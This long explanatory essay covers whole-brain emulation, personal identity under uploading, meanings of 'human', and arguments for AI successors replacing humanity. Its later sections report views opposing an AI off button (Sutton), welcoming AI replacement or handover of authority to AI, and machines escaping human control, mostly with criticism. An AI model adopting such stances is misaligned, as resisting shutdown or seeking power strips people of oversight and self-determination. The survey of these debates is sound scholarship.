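1. **Preserve.** Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig's brain so well that its connections still looked intact under an electron microscope. Fixing kills the cells, so nobody can go through it and keep a living brain.
2. **Scan.** Machines cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and electron microscopes photograph each slice.
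3. **Trace.** Software follows every neuron through the stack of images and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People then correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.
4. **Infer how each cell behaves.** The wiring doesn't show how easily a neuron fires or how its synapses change with learning. Researchers estimate this from the cell's shape and molecules, or from recordings of living brains.
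5. **Simulate.** A computer updates all the model neurons in tiny steps of time, and connects them to a real or virtual body.

The table shows how far researchers have got, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues' figures.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in about ten animals | About half | Basic movements |
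| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospitals | Highly simplified activity |

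Inferring how the cells behave is the weakest part of the process. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time. Even the worm's small brain can be hard to record. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and no current software can follow all the shapes its body takes. Recordings also provide little information about the chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond, for instance when an animal is hungry. Several models often fit passive recordings equally well, so to tell them apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

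The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, tried to map wiring and record activity in the same animal. The team recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the same cubic millimetre of tissue and traced its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it, though people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In a related study, an artificial neural network trained on recordings from mouse cortex learned to predict how neurons would respond to kinds of images that were not in its training data. The network did not copy the mouse's wiring, so by the definition above it simulates the cortex rather than emulating it.

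### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

The adult fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presents the FlyWire consortium's map of a female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Two maps published in 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. The first, published in June, covers about 160,000 neurons. It suggests that local circuits near the legs and wings often control behaviour without a central command, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the second map in September. It covers more than 166,000 neurons of the male nervous system, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

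In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring of the female fly's brain into a working model. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical the sending neuron probably releases determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. When the team activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to those that drive feeding, much as in real flies, which is striking because the model contains little besides wiring. But Schons notes that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

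On 8 March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems made a much bigger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), saying that his company had connected Shiu's model to a virtual body with "91% behavior accuracy". A video of the virtual fly walking, grooming and eating reached millions of people. Eon Systems' technical account from two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes how the system works but doesn't give the 91 per cent figure. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". Controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements then move the legs.

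So the brain model doesn't generate the walking movements. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script of three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further, arguing that even random signals could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a capable body. The video therefore can't show whether the brain model is right. A better test would compare the model's internal activity with that of living flies, for instance in the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing.

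Eon Systems concedes most of this. It says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and it calls the brain activity from the separate vision model it used "somewhat decorative". Andregg argues in defence that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replies that, by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as was any other model built on real wiring. People could no longer tell from the word "upload" whether a particular animal had been carried over into a computer, which is the only reason the word matters for survival.

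### The same job on a human brain

A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The table applies some current mapping rates to the human brain. The scanning estimate is scaled up by brain volume from a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping a mouse brain, which Schons describes. The proofreading estimate assumes that a human neuron takes no longer to check than a mouse neuron.

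| Task | Present rate or record | What a human brain would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 20 electron microscopes for 5 years per mouse brain | The same 20 microscopes for about 14,000 years |
| Checking the tracing by hand | 40 hours or more per mouse neuron | 1.7 billion working years |
| Recording activity | 20 million measurements a second | 17 trillion measurements a second |
| Simulating | 14,000 graphics chips, with simplified wiring, at 1/120 of real speed | At least 20,000 better chips |

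Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing the images at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, where one zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The website of the same project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives half as much, which is what you would get by storing one byte per point instead of two. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which might reduce the higher figure to about 20 exabytes, or 20 million terabytes.

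Some of these numbers are falling quickly. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER cuts human checking about 80-fold, though more than 20 million working years of checking would remain. In expansion microscopy, a swelling polymer enlarges the tissue up to twenty times, so researchers can trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes and use coloured dyes to see which molecules each one contains. Schons now thinks that researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The Wellcome report had expected up to 17 years and billions of dollars.

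Recording activity in a living brain faces physical limits that imaging a preserved one doesn't. Researchers can image dead tissue for as long as they need, but electrodes damage the tissue they pass through and light doesn't reach far into a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammals' brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would probably depend on working out each neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules alone, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

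A team at Fudan University in China ran the simulation in the table in 2024, with all 86 billion neurons. It covered about five minutes of brain time, which takes ten hours at that speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution about a million times coarser than a single cell, and gave each neuron only 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The simulation therefore reproduced only a rough outline of the researcher's brain and was not an upload of that person.

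The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic, says they depend on succeeding with a smaller animal first, and allows another 20 to 50 years for the human brain. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away.

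That date is for emulating a human brain in general, not for uploading a particular person. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps, so Schons expects the first human emulations to work like a human brain but have no particular person's memories. Copying one person requires getting the details of that person's synapses right, and we don't yet know how much detail a memory or a character trait depends on.

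### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Even if engineers overcame all this, many people would still refuse to have their brains sliced up so that a computer could run a copy. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a less alarming route in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program that behaves as the layer does. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the program. Once she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next one. By the end, her skull is empty and she has been conscious throughout.

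Chalmers argues that a person could survive gradual brain replacement in the 2010 paper that also contains his premises about machine intelligence. He imagines engineers replacing 1 per cent of a man called Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. It seems hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month, when 99 per cent of the system is unchanged. But if he survives each month, then after a hundred months he has survived the replacement of his whole brain. Chalmers then speeds the process up, from months to minutes to seconds, and asks at what speed Dave would stop surviving. If there is no such speed, Dave would survive even if his whole brain were replaced at once.

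A critic can object that small steps add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. A defender can answer that there is no exact point at which a heap stops being a heap, but a person is either alive or dead, so Dave would have to die in a particular month. Anyone who thinks survival can be partial will not accept that answer.

The other way is to argue that the material matters. Supporters of replacement often point out that the body already replaces most of the brain's molecules over the years. This shows that we can survive a change of atoms, which is a much smaller change than going from living cells to circuits. A neuron stays alive while its molecules are replaced, and most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime.

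Gradual replacement is also harder than it sounds. At 1 per cent a month, surgeons would have to replace about 330 neurons every second for more than eight years, and connect each replacement to thousands of other neurons inside a working brain. Nobody has replaced even one neuron in a person with an artificial equivalent. One advantage over slicing is that engineers could watch each neuron at work before replacing it.

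### Would anyone be conscious at the end?

Dave's replacement would talk and act like Dave, but it might have no experiences. Chalmers tried to rule this out in 1995 with an argument about fading qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. If the finished circuits had none, Dave's qualia would have to either vanish all at once, when a single neuron is replaced, or fade as more neurons are replaced.

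A sudden disappearance seems arbitrary, since replacing one neuron in 86 billion would take Dave from a full inner life to none. If the qualia fade, halfway through the replacement Dave sees a faint pink where he used to see bright red. But the new parts do the same job as the old ones, so all the processes behind his judgements run as before, and he still says that he sees bright red. He would be alert and reasonable but completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that the qualia never fade.

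Some people are this wrong about what they experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, who have gone blind through brain damage, insist that they can see. But they also bump into furniture, and their reasoning about their sight is clearly disturbed. Dave's case is different because, by assumption, his behaviour and reasoning have not changed.

The philosopher John Searle, best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, had described the same operation in 1992 and thought it could turn out in several ways. The patient's mind might carry on as before. She might stop seeing while her voice, no longer under her control, went on describing what was in front of her. Or she might stay fully conscious inside a paralysed body. Searle held that the brain's particular biology causes consciousness, as the stomach's causes digestion, so only experiment could show whether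 a given chip can cause it too.

Searle's frightening picture of a patient unable to control what her own voice says has a weakness. Something has to carry her new thought, "I'm going blind". The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, and the chips do what the lost neurons did. If the thought isn't in either, Searle has to say that a person's thoughts can be completely independent of everything her brain is doing, which is hard to reconcile with his own claim that the brain causes them.

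Searle's other argument applies more directly to emulation. He saw no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to be conscious than to expect a computer model of a storm to make anyone wet. A critic can reply that simulating some processes also carries them out. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding two numbers does add them. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, and neither side has found a way to settle it. Searle's objection is weaker in the case of Moravec's patient if her new parts are physical devices that send real signals to real neurons, as an artificial heart pumps real blood.

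Susan Schneider, a philosopher who has written widely on enhancing the mind, is more cautious than Chalmers. His argument concerns a perfect functional duplicate of a neuron, but nobody knows whether one can be made in silicon, and a company might sell a cheaper substitute. She recommends waiting for evidence and suggests a test in which surgeons replace a small part of the brain that supports consciousness, then ask the patient whether anything is missing. If the patient reported a loss that no improvement to the chip could fix, that would be good evidence that the material cannot support consciousness. A report that nothing was missing would be weaker evidence that it can, because a chip that worked well enough would produce the same report whether or not the experience was still there.

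If Chalmers's fading-qualia argument is right, somebody would be conscious after the last neuron was replaced, but the argument doesn't show that this person would be Dave.

### The copy that leaves the original alive

In a thought experiment, a scanner far beyond present technology records the whole brain of a woman named Ruth without harming it, and a computer runs the copy. The copy remembers her childhood and her walk to the clinic and is sure that it is Ruth, while Ruth gets up and goes home.

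On the simplest psychological account, a later being is you if it has your memories, beliefs and character. Moravec and Kurzweil hold views of this kind, in which a person is a pattern that different materials can carry. But once Ruth has been copied, two beings fit the description. They can't both be Ruth, because then they would be the same person, and one is on a bus while the other is in a computer. If the technician offered to kill Ruth painlessly now that her copy was running, she would still feel that she had something to lose.

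Duplication is less remote than the scanner example suggests, because today's methods destroy the original brain but leave a file that anyone can run twice. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how hobbyists put the male fly's wiring into video games within weeks of its publication. One version stores the wiring in about 23 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. If an upload of a person were as easy to duplicate, two copies could wake up with equal claims to be that person, with no original left to prefer.

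Defenders of the psychological account usually add a rule that you survive only if you have a single successor. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that whether the copy is Ruth depends on whether a technician in another room has switched off the original or secretly started a second copy. It is strange that your survival should depend on something that makes no difference to you or to the being that might be you.

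Schneider concludes that an upload is a copy of a person, not the same person. She argues that a program, like an equation, is an abstract thing that has no location and doesn't do anything, so a person can at most be the particular thing that runs it. People also move through space and time along a continuous path, while the upload appears in a new place all at once. That objection doesn't apply to gradual replacement, where the path is unbroken, but she worries that a series of changes could end a person at some point without the person or the doctors noticing.

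In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that destroys your body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He then imagined a newer model that leaves you alive on Earth, but with a damaged heart and only a few days to live. You can talk to your replica, who will love your family and finish your book. Parfit thought that dying while your replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people feel that it is nearly as bad as dying without a replica.

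His reason is that what matters in survival is the relation that normally comes with identity, not identity itself. In this relation, later experiences and actions grow out of your present memories, intentions and character. One person can have this relation to two successors but can't be identical to both. If having one successor would give you everything worth wanting in survival, having a second can't take that away. Once you know what will be physically and psychologically connected to what, the question "But will it be me?" has no deeper answer left to discover.

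Parfit found this view consoling, but many people can't believe it. Ruth's fear of the technician doesn't go away when someone tells her that identity is unimportant. The fear may be a habit that evolved in creatures that never had copies, or it may be evidence that the view leaves something out. An actual upload couldn't settle the dispute. Whichever theory is true, the copy would say that it had survived, because it would remember being Ruth and going to sleep.

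### Minds that keep growing

Even if uploading worked perfectly, Vinge wrote, a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To live forever, a mind would have to keep growing, and Vinge asked whether, once it had become great enough and looked back, it could have any fellow-feeling with the soul it started as.

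In Parfit's terms, two selves are psychologically *connected* if direct links join them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that the later self carries out. They are *continuous* if an unbroken chain of strongly connected selves joins them, even if the first and last selves have no direct links. Parfit counted selves on consecutive days as strongly connected if they had at least half the usual number of links.

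Suppose that 90 per cent of a person's direct links survive each year, and that each has the same chance of surviving. After *t* years, the share remaining is 0.9^*t*.

| Years | Direct links remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

Each day's loss is far smaller than Parfit's standard allows, since losing 10 per cent of the links a year means losing about 0.03 per cent a day. Yet after 50 years only one link in 200 is left. Real people probably keep more, because some memories and traits last much longer than others. The theories of identity lead to quite different conclusions about this case and the earlier ones.

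| What survival requires | Brain destroyed, one copy runs | Copy runs, original lives | Gradual replacement | 50 years at 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same living organism | Death | The original survives | Death, at the latest when the body goes | Survival |
| The same brain, changing slowly | Death | The original survives | Possibly survival | Survival |
| Psychological continuity with a single successor | Survival | Neither, unless a further rule favours the original | Survival | Survival |
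| The same soul | Depends on where the soul goes | Presumably the original survives | Depends on where the soul goes | Survival |
| Parfit: ask what matters instead | About as good as survival | Both have what matters | About as good as survival | Little of what matters is left |

Parfit's answer stands out in the last column because he thought connectedness mattered more than continuity. On his view, a 30-year-old has less reason to care about herself at 80 than about herself next year, and very little reason to pay for a place in a computer that will run for a thousand years. If she cared only about continuity, she would have reason to look forward to all thousand years.

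Vinge's version is more puzzling because his later being is "everything the original was, but vastly more", so it hasn't forgotten anything. If a mind doubled its contents every century and lost nothing, the original person would make up less than a thousandth of it after a thousand years. An unbroken chain would still connect the two, but the whole of that human life might matter to the later being about as much as one afternoon at the age of four matters to an adult.

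A mind could avoid such growth by forgetting, which would let it stay the same size and still find things new, so Vinge's tape loop would not be inevitable. But forgetting brings back the problem shown in the first table, so a very long life seems to wear away the earlier self through either growth or forgetting. Vinge also expected stranger changes, in which minds copy and merge pieces of themselves and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He wondered whether the speed of the connection might determine where one self ends and another begins. If so, two minds that exchanged thoughts fast enough would be one, and would become two again when the link slowed.

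The growing mind's first century can still have value for the person who began it, despite all this. Most adults have little in common with the child they were at four, but few people think that child died. The child lived through the years in between, and each year was enough like the one before that she could want it for herself.

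## Would the result still be human, and would that be a loss?

Someone who survived all these changes might no longer be human, depending on what "human" means. Writers on the singularity use the word in at least five ways: to refer to a biological species, a nature that all people share, the abilities and course of life typical of people, membership of a moral community, and people's control over their own affairs. A being can be human in some of these senses and not in others, so the prediction that existence will stop being human is several predictions, not all of which describe something bad.

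### One person, five verdicts

Suppose a woman named Mara grew up in the ordinary way and had artificial layers of cortex added in middle age. These layers now do nine-tenths of her thinking and make her far better at mathematics, languages and planning than anyone alive today. Assume that she is still the same person and that the layers are part of her mind, though both assumptions are open to doubt.

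| Sense of "human" | Is Mara human? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biological species | Yes | A breeding barrier between people like her and everyone else |
| Shared human nature | Mostly | Losing ordinary feelings such as love and fear |
| Typical capacities and life course | No | Layers that only restored normal abilities |
| Moral community | Yes | Losing the kind of self that can make and keep a promise |
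| Control over her own affairs | It depends | Who can alter the layers or switch them off |

The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Mara's implants don't affect whom she can have children with, so she is still human by this definition. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses Mayr's concept in *Humanity's End* (2010), which argues against radical enhancement. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) explains that Agar thinks posthumans would appear only if enhancement created reproductive barriers. Preferences can also be barriers. If people with artificial cortex stopped wanting partners without it, they might eventually become a separate species, even if nobody's brain had changed any further. Roden objects that Mayr's concept doesn't apply to beings that don't reproduce sexually, such as uploads. Genetic engineers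 could also move genes between species, which would make breeding barriers less important.

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, defined human nature in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from its genes. Mara's new abilities are neither typical nor genetic, but many of her other traits may be both. Essentialists have a stricter requirement, a property that every human must have, such as the ability to deliberate about what to do. Mara has that ability, but a Martian could have it too, so it can't be enough to make someone human. Roden doubts that such essences exist, because biologists explain species by the history of particular populations, without appealing to essences.

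Mara fails the test of typical capacities. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far above what any present human can reach without new technology. He lists three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and responding emotionally to life. By this definition, Mara is posthuman because of how well she thinks, whatever her brain is made of. If a stroke had destroyed most of her cortex and the artificial layers had only brought her back to normal, she would not be posthuman. A man who was still fit at 170 would be posthuman even if his brain were entirely biological. Neither Mara's thinking nor the man's fitness changes what species they belong to, so a being can be human and posthuman at once.

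Membership in the moral community depends on what someone can do and suffer, not on descent. Mara can keep promises, take the blame for breaking them and claim rights against others. She might lose this standing if her mind became so closely networked with other minds that no lasting self remained. Roden suggests that such a being might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse.

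Her control over her own affairs depends on facts outside her head. She would have less control than an ordinary person if the company that made the layers could change her preferences with an update, but she might govern her life better than an ordinary person does if she understood the layers and nobody else could alter them. This sense of "human" also applies to whole societies. Unaltered people in a world run by machines would be human by the other four tests, but they would have lost control over their own affairs, which most adults value highly.

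### Is going beyond limits what makes us human?

Kurzweil would have no doubt that Mara is still human. He defines humanity by its urge to reach past its limits, so Mara is doing what people have always done. He applies the same idea to AI in his 2024 book. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he expects people to absorb AIs into themselves, so that whatever the AIs achieve will be ours.

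He is right that technology has long been changing people. Roden cites evidence that dairy farming favoured people whose genes let them digest milk as adults. He also describes the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory that early use of symbols created a social world that favoured brains suited to language. If Deacon is right, our ancestors' inventions helped produce the brains that Kurzweil wants to extend.

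The urge to exceed limits is a poor definition of being human. Many people are content with their limits and are no less human for it, while a machine that kept trying to improve itself would count as human. The definition also makes Kurzweil's prediction that we will remain human impossible to refute, because any technical change to people, however extreme, would count as exceeding a limit. Even if a critic accepts his use of the word "human", they can still ask whether childhood, friendship, ageing or death would survive in a form that people now would recognise.

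### Leaving the human system

Roden proposes a test based on a being's place in a larger system rather than on what it is like inside. He distinguishes the narrow human, meaning the species, from the Wide Human, the worldwide system of people and their languages, laws, cities and machines. Something belongs to this system if it depends on the system to keep working and contributes to it in some way. People, domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes all belong.

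A wide descendant is anything that results from a technical process caused by part of the human network or by an earlier wide descendant. This covers genetically altered children, uploads and AIs. On Roden's disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if technical changes have taken it out of the network, or if it descends from a being that left in this way. It must be able to function and reproduce without the network. Roden compares this to an animal going feral.

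Mara isn't posthuman by this standard, because she needs electricity, spare parts and surgeons. Nor were the AI systems that Roden had in mind, which people had to build, maintain and power. A hermit who lives off the land isn't posthuman either, since no technical alteration took him out of society. Roden thinks a disconnection could also be slow or partial. For example, beings who stopped thinking in anything like sentences might find it increasingly hard to take part in our conversations and institutions, and gradually separate from us as a new species does.

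Roden's thesis fits Vinge's picture, in which machines escape human control, better than Kurzweil's. If everyone merged with machines at about the same pace, the whole system would change without anyone leaving it, so there might be no posthumans in Roden's sense, however strange life became. A fairly stupid machine that could mine its own materials and copy itself would count as a posthuman, although Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to manage this. His test measures independence, not whether an independent being's life is better or worse than ours.

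### What people might lose

Fukuyama worries most about equality. People differ enormously in talent, but modern politics rests on the assumption that everyone has some quality that deserves equal respect, which he calls Factor X. He thinks it comes from the way reason, language and emotion combine in a whole human being. He fears that the belief in equal rights would not last if some people altered this combination and others didn't. He also thinks that our good and bad traits are closely connected. Someone who couldn't feel jealousy might not be able to love, and a people without aggression could not defend itself.

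*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* places Fukuyama among the "bioconservatives", who oppose using technology to change human nature and fear that doing so would undermine human dignity. A supporter of enhancement can reply that people already have equal rights despite unequal abilities. The law gives a brilliant adult and a slow one the same vote because both can run their own lives, and Mara would still get only one vote. This reply explains why equality would still be justified better than it explains how equality would survive, and Fukuyama raises both concerns. Equal rights also depend on nobody being strong enough to ignore them, and a group with vastly superior minds might be strong enough.

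The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), worried about parents designing their children's genes. A girl whose parents push her to play the piano can argue with them later and give it up, but she can't argue with a gene they picked to make her musical. Habermas thought that she might then be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, and that she and her designers could never be equals in this respect. One objection is that nobody chooses their own genes. He would answer that genes we get by chance aren't part of another person's plan for us.

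This argument doesn't apply to Mara, who chose for herself as an adult, but it does apply to Vinge's suggestion that a fast brain interface might have to be in place while an embryo's brain develops. The argument also raises a problem for artificial minds, since engineers have to give an AI some character and there is no undesigned version they could leave alone.

Agar objects more generally that some experiences and ways of living are valuable to members of one species but not to members of another. A long walk up a hill with a friend is valuable to us partly because we get tired and because an afternoon is a noticeable part of a life. It might be worth nothing to a being that never tired and lived for ten thousand years. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which leaves such values in place, and rejects only radical enhancement.

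His argument is compatible with posthumans having excellent lives and no regrets. He argues that we still have good reasons to want human lives for ourselves and our children, just as parents can care most about their own children without thinking them better than others. The change is therefore a real loss for people who anticipate it now, even though anyone looking back may not see it as one.

### What people might gain

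Bostrom argues the opposite, that some possible posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman in some way could be very good for most people alive today. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he doesn't address whether any of this is feasible or what its costs, risks and social effects would be.

People buy safer cars and demand higher pay for dangerous work, which suggests that they care a great deal about staying alive and well. In one survey, only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64 per cent said that reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. What people say about long lives in the abstract may therefore be a poor guide to what they would choose, although wanting to live to 100 is very different from wanting to live to 1,000.

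For the other capacities, Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon. Bostrom says it would be reasonable to expect so much land to contain something valuable. Similarly, posthumans could have a far wider range of thoughts, emotions and lives than humans can, and it would be odd if the small human part of that range already contained all the best ones.

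The size of the range is a good reason to think it includes something better than human life. But it has equal room for worse lives, and the argument doesn't help us find the good ones. The tribe had a great advantage over us because its sage had seen the land.

Bostrom discusses the objection, close to Agar's view, that each kind of being has its own way of flourishing. On this view, a clover does not do better by turning into a rhododendron, because a thriving clover is doing just as well as a thriving rhododendron. Part of his answer compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has lost some of an infant's abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent, and has different pleasures and friends, but nobody thinks the infant would have been better off staying an infant. Bostrom argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard someone who didn't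 as unfortunate.

Agar's side can reply that a child grows into a life that the adults around her already lead, and they can tell her it is worth having. Nobody can yet say that about posthuman life. Bostrom's own picture also includes some losses. Even early in the change, while your abilities are still within the human range, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones with more serious interests. Readers may disagree about whether this is an improvement.

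Bostrom thinks the case that you would remain yourself is strongest if the change is gradual, each step is your own free and competent choice, and you keep your old abilities, memories and relationships. These are also reasonable conditions for the change to be good for you. Vinge instead expects a transition that throws away the human rules "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Bostrom's arguments therefore support slow, voluntary enhancement much better than they support a singularity.

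### Should people welcome successors?

Some writers see no need for people to change, because machines could carry on in their place. Moravec called such machines "mind children" in his 1988 book. He expected them to inherit human culture without human biology, and hoped that people would accept retirement as ageing parents do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children."

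In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He says that a descendant, in the general theory of evolution, is any later thing that something causes and that shares its tendencies. DNA is only one way of passing these on. Human evolution has long been mostly cultural, and AIs are now inheriting nearly all the culture they can. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and Hanson thinks we should see AIs as descendants rather than rivals.

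Hanson accepts that, by this definition, a novel is also a descendant of its author, and a pebble that you kick into another pebble is a descendant too. He adds that the descendants most worth indulging share more of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and are likely to last. The harm condition matters most here, since machines that displaced our children would fail it. A commenter on the essay objects more simply that people are attached to particular human beings and to humanity, not to descendants as such.

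The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, compares AIs to children to argue against controlling them. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing wrong. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. But someone can agree about DNA and still object to the killing, because murder wrongs the person killed. Parents also have ways to raise a child without an off button, and evolution has already shaped the child's nature for living among people.

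The idea has a small organised following. In September 2025 the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the former congressman Brad Carson told the meeting that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many people took this as a call to replace humanity.

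The best argument for letting AIs replace people is that the quality of minds matters and not their species. If AIs could have richer experiences and behave better than people, a future full of them might contain more of everything worth valuing. The claim about quality is plausible, but it doesn't follow that AIs should replace people. A hospital must not let one patient die because another would lead a better life, and people and good machines might be able to share the world. The argument also works only if the machines would in fact have richer experiences and behave better.

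*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists qualities that humanity's successors should have. They should be conscious, be many distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and care about things like art and philosophy. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make them, but it might have no use for music. The list seems sensible, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so people could hand over the world to machines that experienced nothing and never find out.

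*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views might spread anyway because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and an ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. This explanation would hold whether or not the views were true, so it isn't an argument against them.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile P. Torres (2026), a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's futurists, argues that the debate about AI successors obscures a more common view. Many people who reject replacement by machines, Torres argues, still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. This difference could decide whether people who merge with machines survive. It would matter much less to people who wanted to stay as they were, because former humans could push them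 aside as thoroughly as machines could.

### As animals stand to us

People might also survive with no say in their future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that people who build AI in San Francisco commonly hope a benevolent machine will take charge and keep everyone comfortable. One of them told her that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying, which he feared most. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Musk as saying that people will become "like pet Labradors". A Labrador can have a very good life, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds.

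The question became a public dispute in November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed people would and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute this view to him. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He also distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug. People who delegate a job can normally still decide what they want done, though this gets harder to ensure as the jobs get bigger.

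Vinge's worst case is much darker than life as a pet. He wrote that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and compared our position after the singularity to that of animals today, which people treat in many different ways. Posthumans would still need a lot of work done that called for human-level intelligence, and they might use minds like ours as components of larger ones. Some of these minds would do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human but so single-minded that today they would be put in a mental hospital. Perhaps none would be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing to humanity left.

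People often justify their use of animals by their own greater intelligence, but the same reasoning would entitle far greater minds to use people. Avoiding this conclusion requires a moral line with animals on one side and both people and the new minds on the other. The philosopher Allen Buchanan draws that line at personhood. He thinks everyone above this threshold has equal moral status, just as a genius has no more rights than other adults. Agar, however, argued in a 2013 article that beings with a higher status than persons are possible, and that they might be justified in sacrificing us for their benefit, as researchers sacrifice animals in medical experiments. He took this as a reason not to create them.

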